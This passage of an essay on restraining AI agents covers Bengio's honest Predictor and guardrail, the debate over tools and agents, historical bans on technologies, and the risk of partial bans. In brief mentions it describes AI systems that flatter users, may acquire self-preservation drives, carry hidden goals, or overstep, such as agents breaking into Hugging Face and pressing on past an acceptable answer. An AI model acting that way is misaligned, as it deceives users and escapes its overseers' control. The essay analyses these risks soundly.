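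Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail. At its centre is a model called the Predictor. Given a statement y and some background x, the Predictor estimates

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

where D is the training data and P is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give y after taking all of D into account.

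Before training, software would separate claims from facts. If a company claims in a brochure that a drug is safe, the data would record only that the company made the claim. The Predictor would then use that claim and the rest of the data to estimate whether the drug is safe. Ordinary language models learn to continue text as a person would, and Bengio and colleagues think the models may pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the process.

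The Predictor would also learn only from a fixed set of data, so training would never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, such as a change in what somebody does. A chatbot that developers reward for pleasing users, by contrast, can learn to flatter them.

A separate program, the guardrail, would compare the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. It would measure each risk in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If p is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. If the limit on this rise were 2, the guardrail would withhold the answer.

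The main safety result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue, without measuring either, that R is tiny because a Predictor would have to mislead people consistently over many answers to cause serious harm, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards this. The paper states what the software for separating claims from facts must do, but does not supply a finished method.

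The result covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not unintentional errors, deliberate misuse, or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor.

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing the system in Montreal. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff and no finished product in July 2026. That month the chip company NVIDIA donated computing power for training and testing the system's main parts. LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that other companies can attach to their existing models, and it is also researching ways to build agents on the Predictor.

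*AI Safety* (2026) gives the Predictor a similar role. If an agent proposed installing a software update, for instance, the Predictor would forecast the consequences before the agent could go ahead. This could make agents safer, but it would also make them easier to sell. The Predictor is closer to a filter on a factory chimney, which makes an existing technology less harmful, than to the substitutes that replaced CFCs.

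### Leaving out autonomy, or part of it

In the campaign Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes that nobody build AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at the same time until developers can guarantee that they are secure. He argues that "Tool AI", which lacks the full combination, can provide most of the benefits people want. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is intelligent but narrow and takes no actions, while a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive.

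This would still allow many useful agents. But an office agent gets much of its autonomy from the software around a general-purpose model, so a company could remove the autonomy to satisfy a rule, and a customer could add it back.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, calls for a norm against full autonomy, which few have taken up. It also divides autonomy more finely, ranking systems by how much the model decides. This table shows the ranking with everyday examples.

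| What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|
| Only its own answer | Summarises a customer's complaint |
| Which part of a program runs next | Sends the complaint to the right department |
| Which tool to use, and how | Looks up the customer's order |
| What to do next and when to stop | Handles the refund from start to finish |
| What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to deal with a case nobody planned for |

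They object to the last level and prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which a person keeps some control. Coding agents already write and run code for millions of users, usually within limits the developer sets. Whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on how well those limits hold, and OpenAI's limits failed in July 2026.

### The argument that tools lose to agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thinks substitutes of this kind will fail. Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, answers Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds a good route and leaves the driving to a person. Branwen replies that people want to arrive without having to drive.

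Much of the argument is about speed. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, of which the AI works for 54 and a person spends 6 checking and approving. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about 6.5 minutes, which is only nine times faster, and the person accounts for 92% of that time. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI improves.

The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where each team pairs a person with a computer, human judgement at first helped the computer. Branwen writes that by about 2007, players increasingly won because the person on the other team had made a mistake.

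Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose what to study, run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one, while a tool has to learn from whatever data people give it. And since an agent can always choose just to answer, it should never do worse than a tool. That assumes the agent knows when to stop, but many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face already had an acceptable answer and carried on.

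The point about learning is also less certain than the point about speed. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without taking any actions. A Predictor could suggest experiments for scientists to run, and medical experiments often take so long that waiting a few hours for human approval would hardly matter. The delay would matter much more in software, where an agent can test an idea in seconds. Bengio himself told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible".

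### Turning a predictor into an agent

A substitute for agents has a weakness that the substitutes for CFCs did not have. Nobody could turn the new coolant in a refrigerator back into CFCs, but a programmer can turn a good predictor into an agent with a short loop of code:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
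4. Add the result to the background information and start again.

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, a developer published a free program called AutoGPT that prompted the model in a similar loop. AutoGPT often got stuck, and making agents reliable took further training. But a better predictor would make fewer mistakes in step 2 and so need less help.

Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use the Predictor inside an agent. They argue that the agent's goal would at least be written in code that an auditor could read, and that the guardrail could block harmful actions. This is an advantage over an agent with hidden goals, but it depends on who runs the system, because anyone with a copy of the Predictor could leave out the guardrail.

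### How large a gap the other mechanisms must cover

In the hypothetical example of the developer's choice, an agent was worth 100 and cost 40, while a system that only advises was worth 60 and cost 20, so the agent's advantage was 20. If faster models raised the agent's value to 200 but the adviser's only to 90, because a person still has to act on the advice, the advantage would grow to 90 at the same costs. The table shows how large each change, on its own, would have to be to cancel that advantage.

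| Change | Advantage of 20 | Advantage of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave after an accident, a protest or a state's renunciation | Agent loses 20% of its value | Agent loses 45% |
| Liability, if the agent's risk of an accident is 5 percentage points higher | Damages of 400 | Damages of 1,800 |
| A norm that makes skilled staff harder to hire | Agent costs 50% more | Agent costs 225% more |
| A fine, with an even chance of being caught | 40 | 180 |
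| A better adviser | Worth a third more | Worth twice as much |

A better substitute also makes every other mechanism more effective. If the adviser's value rose from 60 to 75 in the first case, the advantage would shrink from 20 to 5, and a fine of just over 10 would be enough, instead of just over 40.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the advantage of agents over advisers varies widely between jobs. Hugging Face's agents saved the company days of work when they reconstructed the July attack, and an adviser that waited for a person at every step would have lost much of that saving. But McKinsey's survey found no growth in the share of smaller organisations scaling up agents, so many of them may not yet see much to gain. Usage figures can't establish how large the advantage is, because they don't show what the same customers would pay for a good adviser.

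Customers may accept semi-autonomous agents more readily than any other substitute. If the person in the 60-minute job approved only the riskiest steps, and spent 18 seconds on them instead of 6 minutes, the whole job would take about 50 seconds with the faster AI. That is 71 times faster than before. The company would keep most of the speed, but it would still be using an agent, and safety would depend on whether somebody had correctly identified the risky steps in advance.

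## How the successes and failures compare

History shows that societies can hold back a technology for decades, but it doesn't show how often their attempts succeed. Researchers who collect cases of restraint have looked for places where it worked, while writers who think technology is unstoppable mostly choose technologies that spread. None of the four standard cases closely resembles AI agents, which already make money, have military uses and are easy to copy.

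### Three collections of cases

Maas has compiled the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases of technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built. They include a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a 250-year restriction on firearms in Japan. Maas has rated how strong the restraint was and how well the lesson might transfer to advanced AI, but calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more analysis, so the list is useful for finding examples but unreliable for statistics.

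AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. A company that drops a product only because it would lose money does not count. The project's catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three investigated cases (nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials) and eleven that AI Impacts considers plausible but has not investigated, such as airships and fracking.

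Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, asked how much protests had mattered. Harrison chose six technologies that had something in common with AI, spent two to five hours on each, and estimated

influence = chance of the outcome with protests − chance without them

| Outcome | Estimated influence, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Harvard halts a geoengineering test | 30 to 60 |
| Europe stops approving genetically modified crops | 30 to 50 |
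| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| Governments first ban CFCs | 5 to 25 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme | 1 to 15 |

These figures are the judgement of one person, Harrison, who took only a short look and has taken part in AI protests. The study also leaves out technologies without a significant protest movement, so it can't show how often technologies stop without one. Harrison set aside the American supersonic airliner because technical problems and costs may have mattered more than the campaign.

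Europe's halt on genetically modified crops is the most striking case, because no disaster preceded it and large companies wanted to sell the crops. Europe had stopped approving new ones by 1999 and now grows 0.05% of the world's total. But European farmers could still plant ordinary crops, and the halt didn't stop farmers elsewhere from planting modified ones.

### Geoengineering and human challenge trials

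Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate to counteract global warming. The most discussed method is to spray sunlight-reflecting particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the worldwide benefit.

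Papers on solar geoengineering multiplied after the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on research in 2006, but outdoor experiments still met resistance. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test equipment over northern Sweden without releasing any particles, but called off the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people there. British researchers had cancelled a different experiment in 2012, though their lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. AI Impacts describes a circle in which opponents reject experiments because nobody has shown the method is safe, and nobody can show this without experiments.

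The restraint is now weakening among scientists but growing stronger in American politics. In September 2026 the research organisation Reflective published a plan. Gruener's *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) presents it as a way to decide whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* estimates that the two stages of experiments before any monitored cooling would cost between $340 million and $1.29 billion. Researchers and funders met in Iceland that autumn, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* (2025) describes a surge of state bills to ban the technology and links the surge partly to the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory about aircraft trails.

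In a human challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of vaccinating thousands of people and waiting for some to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first one for a covid vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts attributes the caution to the incentives of ethics boards, which get the blame if a volunteer dies but little credit if a vaccine arrives early.

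Human challenge trials are a weaker example of restraint than they first appear, because caution delayed one use of them in one emergency while other uses grew. AI Impacts cites at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, but *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* found 308 studies, with 15,046 participants, from 1980 to 2021. According to Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery*, the number of trials almost doubled from the 2000s to the 2010s. Ordinary trials were also a good substitute during the pandemic. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, the infectious disease specialist Kirsten Lyke says American researchers could test each vaccine on 30,000 to 40,000 people.

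### The argument that useful technologies always spread

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that societies can't contain general-purpose technologies, which spread across the economy and lead to further inventions. His central claim, quoted by Harrison, is that "proliferation is the default". Suleyman's examples include the Ottoman Empire, which had no printing press until 1727, and Japan, whose rulers shut out most of the world for almost 300 years. Both eventually adopted what they had kept out. Sandberg doubts the Ottoman example because there is little evidence of a comprehensive ban on printing.

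This argument depends largely on its choice of category. A technology counts as general-purpose only after it has spread, so one that governments stopped early could never appear on the list. Harrison objects that a handful of rich companies are building the most advanced AI, whereas individual tinkerers developed the telephone and the car. Harrison also asks how long "the long run" is, since a delay as long as Japan's 300 years would be very useful.

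Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a stronger argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that depends on the size of the gain. They consider whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, and judge it "unlikely" that regulation will prevent this. Governments would want the money and the military advantage. As chips and methods improved, more people could train capable systems, so enforcement would need increasing surveillance. They therefore expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, rather than the regulation of nuclear power.

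Their model also suggests what a rule requiring human work might cost. Suppose people keep a fraction f of all tasks and machines do the rest in unlimited quantities. If the tasks depend on each other to a moderate degree, output rises by a factor of

1 / f²

Output is four times as high if people keep half the tasks, 16 times if they keep a quarter, and 100 times if they keep a tenth. The assumption of unlimited machine labour exaggerates these gains, and Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their others. But the calculation shows why pressure to remove people from the remaining tasks could grow as AI improves.

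Erdil and Besiroglu later wrote *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) with Matthew Barnett for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. (Peter Barnett, who proposes tracking AI chips, is a different person.) In the essay, they apply the argument directly to agents and call the choice between agents and tools "a false choice". They argue that inventions arrive when conditions are ready, citing the fact that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. They dismiss nuclear power as a precedent because other fuels could replace it, and human cloning because any advantage would take decades to appear.

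Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the theory can't be disproved, because its supporters can always say that an unbuilt technology offered no decisive advantage. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. This shows that a society can make a substitute available sooner, but not that it can stop the original technology, since most countries still burn fossil fuels.

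The two sides are closer on history than they seem. Barnett and his co-authors accept that governments may be able to delay a technology. In an earlier essay cited by AI Impacts, Barnett wrote that existing institutions might achieve a 50-year pause in AI research by gradually tightening the rules. AI Impacts finds that most of the global pauses it has examined lasted about that long.

### Britain's bans on exporting machines and workers

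Britain's attempt to stop the Industrial Revolution from spreading abroad is the best historical evidence for the view that restrictions fail when a technology offers large gains. From 1719 the law punished people who recruited skilled workers for jobs abroad, and from 1750 Parliament banned the export of a growing range of tools and machines. In the later years of the ban, a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, and workers who left could lose their nationality and property.

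Many artisans left Britain despite the ban on emigrating. About 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers moved to France between 1710 and 1800. One of them, John Holker, arranged for workers to follow and introduced the spinning jenny there. Parliament allowed artisans to emigrate in 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses government records to show that the policy had become increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

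The receiving countries had no reason to help. Customs officers in Boston asked an emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, how he had got his cutlery tools out of England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line from a satirical poem about forced oaths. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology, but that conclusion is hard to establish. After about a century of bans, British ironmaking was still roughly 35 years ahead of French ironmaking. The bans may have contributed to that lead, but so did abundant British coal, and the long wars with France disrupted trade.

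The bans are also a poor test of a general halt. Britain wanted to keep the machines for itself, so its rivals could see them working and had good reason to copy them. The closest parallel in AI is export controls on chips. A limit on agents that applied equally to domestic and foreign companies would cause less resentment abroad, although each country would still be tempted to cheat.

### Why the lists can't give a success rate

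Suppose people seriously tried to stop 200 technologies and succeeded with 40. A researcher who collects successes will find up to 40 cases and no failures, while one who studies technologies in wide use will find only failures. Neither could work out the 20% success rate. Nobody knows how many failed attempts there were to compare with Maas's 160 candidates.

Some restraint leaves almost no record. A company may drop an idea after one meeting with its lawyers, and a government may classify a weapon it decided not to build. Sandberg notes that American secrecy orders on patents kept inventions out of public view and reduced later work on them, even after officials lifted the orders. AI Impacts suggests that the break-up of the Bell telephone company in the 1980s may have prevented some inventions by fragmenting its laboratory, but nobody could list them because they were never made.

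Other apparent cases of restraint may be commercial failures. Maas's examples include electric cars, which lost ground in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. But batteries of the time stored little energy for their weight, which would have limited electric cars whatever buyers thought of them. Similarly, high fuel use would probably have ended the supersonic airliner later anyway.

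One way to tell the two apart is to look at what happened when the restraint ended. Cessna resumed making small piston aircraft after Congress limited lawsuits, which suggests that liability had been keeping it out. Another way is to compare similar countries, such as Germany and France, which chose opposite policies on reactors with much the same technology available. For biological weapons, secret papers show how little Nixon's advisers thought they were giving up. Most of the cases on Maas's list have not yet been studied this closely.

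Sandberg's list is shorter, with fewer than twenty main examples, but it includes failures as well as successes. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, visible facilities or its use was obvious, when few people wanted it, and when one authority could decide on a ban and enforce it. For example, governments agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and interest in them appears to have stayed low. Bans tended to fail when people had strong reasons to want the technology and could develop it cheaply in places that were hard to monitor.

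### Whether the standard cases were ever dominant

Nuclear power is the only one of the four that came into wide use, and most countries that stopped building reactors kept running the ones they had. Supersonic airliners were expected to become dominant but never did. Governments ran large biological weapons programmes, but American commanders did not want to use the weapons. Germline editing has neither come into wide use nor been expected to dominate, because scientists objected before anyone had a treatment to sell.

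None of these cases shows a society quickly giving up a profitable technology that millions of people already use. CFCs and asbestos come closer, since both were widely used and most of that use ended, but their users could switch to other materials.

AI agents are already in use, so a government would also have to prevent copying. AI Impacts argues that this is much harder than preventing an invention. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, but by its count only the United States and France developed them independently. Developers have shown that agents work, and anyone can download models that can run them.

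### Six conditions for restraint

| Condition | Supersonic airliners | Nuclear power | Germline editing | Biological weapons | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who captures the value | Manufacturers and airlines, if flights pay | Utilities and customers; everyone shares the cleaner air | A few clinics and families | No commercial buyers; doubtful gain for armies | Developers and the businesses that use agents |
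| How many can do it | Very few countries | A few dozen countries | A small but growing number of teams | Most industrial countries | Few can train leading models; very many can build agents |
| Is the activity visible | Yes | Yes | Often not | Often not | Large data centres are; most agents are not |
| Military value | Low | Low for electricity; some overlap with weapons | None at present | Low for nuclear powers | High |
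| Is there a substitute | Slower jets | Coal, gas and renewables | Embryo screening for most couples | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Partly, depending on the job |
| Is partial success enough | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Not for a highly contagious disease | For ordinary accidents, yes; for a global disaster, perhaps not |

The first condition is the least favourable to restraining AI agents. A country that cooled the planet would have to share the benefit with everyone, but an AI company can charge each customer for the work its agents do. The customer also gains directly, through lower costs or faster work, so both would immediately notice what they lost under a ban.

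The number of capable actors depends on what a rule covers. A limit on training leading models could be enforced through the few companies that make advanced chips, while a limit on building agents from existing models would have to reach ordinary programmers.

Even when a technology is cheap, few people may be able to use it. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. Stratospheric geoengineering needs aircraft, which AI Impacts notes are not getting cheaper as quickly as computers.

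Visibility also depends on what a rule covers. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but if an agent only edits files on its owner's computer, nobody else might notice it.

The entry for military value is high because agents could find weaknesses in enemy computers, analyse intelligence and speed up weapons research. States have sometimes given up technologies with military value. Harrison describes how Sweden, which could have built nuclear weapons by the late 1950s, formally abandoned its programme in 1968. Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory by 1995, with American money and technical help. Both examples are encouraging, but neither country was a leading nuclear power, and the leading ones kept their weapons. If AI followed the same pattern, the United States and China would keep their agents. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that even geoengineering is something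 states and companies increasingly pursue for strategic advantage.

AI that only gives advice can replace agents in some work but not all. It may be enough for a doctor who makes the final decision anyway, but a company defending its network against other agents would lose too much time waiting for a person to act on the advice.

### When partial success is enough

Most countries can reduce the danger from nuclear power by closing only some of their reactors. If each reactor carries about the same small risk, closing half of them removes about half the expected harm. AI Impacts doubts that a partial halt would reduce the danger from AI in the same way, because a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. A halt on AI as complete as the one on nuclear power could therefore still fail.

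How much a partial halt helps depends on how dangerous each system is. Suppose that n advanced systems each have the same independent chance p of causing a global disaster. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table compares 100 such systems with the 10 that would remain if a ban stopped 90% of them. The values of p are illustrative.

| Chance of disaster from each system | 100 systems | 10 systems |
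|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 2% | 87% | 18% |
| 50% | Almost certain | 99.9% |

The ban removes about nine tenths of the danger if each system is fairly safe, much as it would with reactors. But if each system has an even chance of causing a disaster, the ban barely reduces the danger unless it stops nearly all of them. Experts disagree widely about which row is most accurate.

Many real systems would share the same model and faults, so they would not be independent. A ban would also deter careful developers more easily than reckless ones, so the ten systems that remained might be more dangerous than average. But a ban that only delayed the systems could give researchers time to make each one safer.

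The AI agents in use today have caused limited harms that add up, such as break-ins at particular companies. Partial success is enough to reduce harms of this kind. For example, a rule that a person must approve large payments would still prevent many losses even if one bank in ten ignored it.

People who expect a single AI system to kill everyone need a ban that is enforced much more strictly but perhaps covers fewer activities. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes halting the development of more capable AI while letting people keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars. Most people would hardly notice such a ban, but one developer who evaded it could defeat its purpose.
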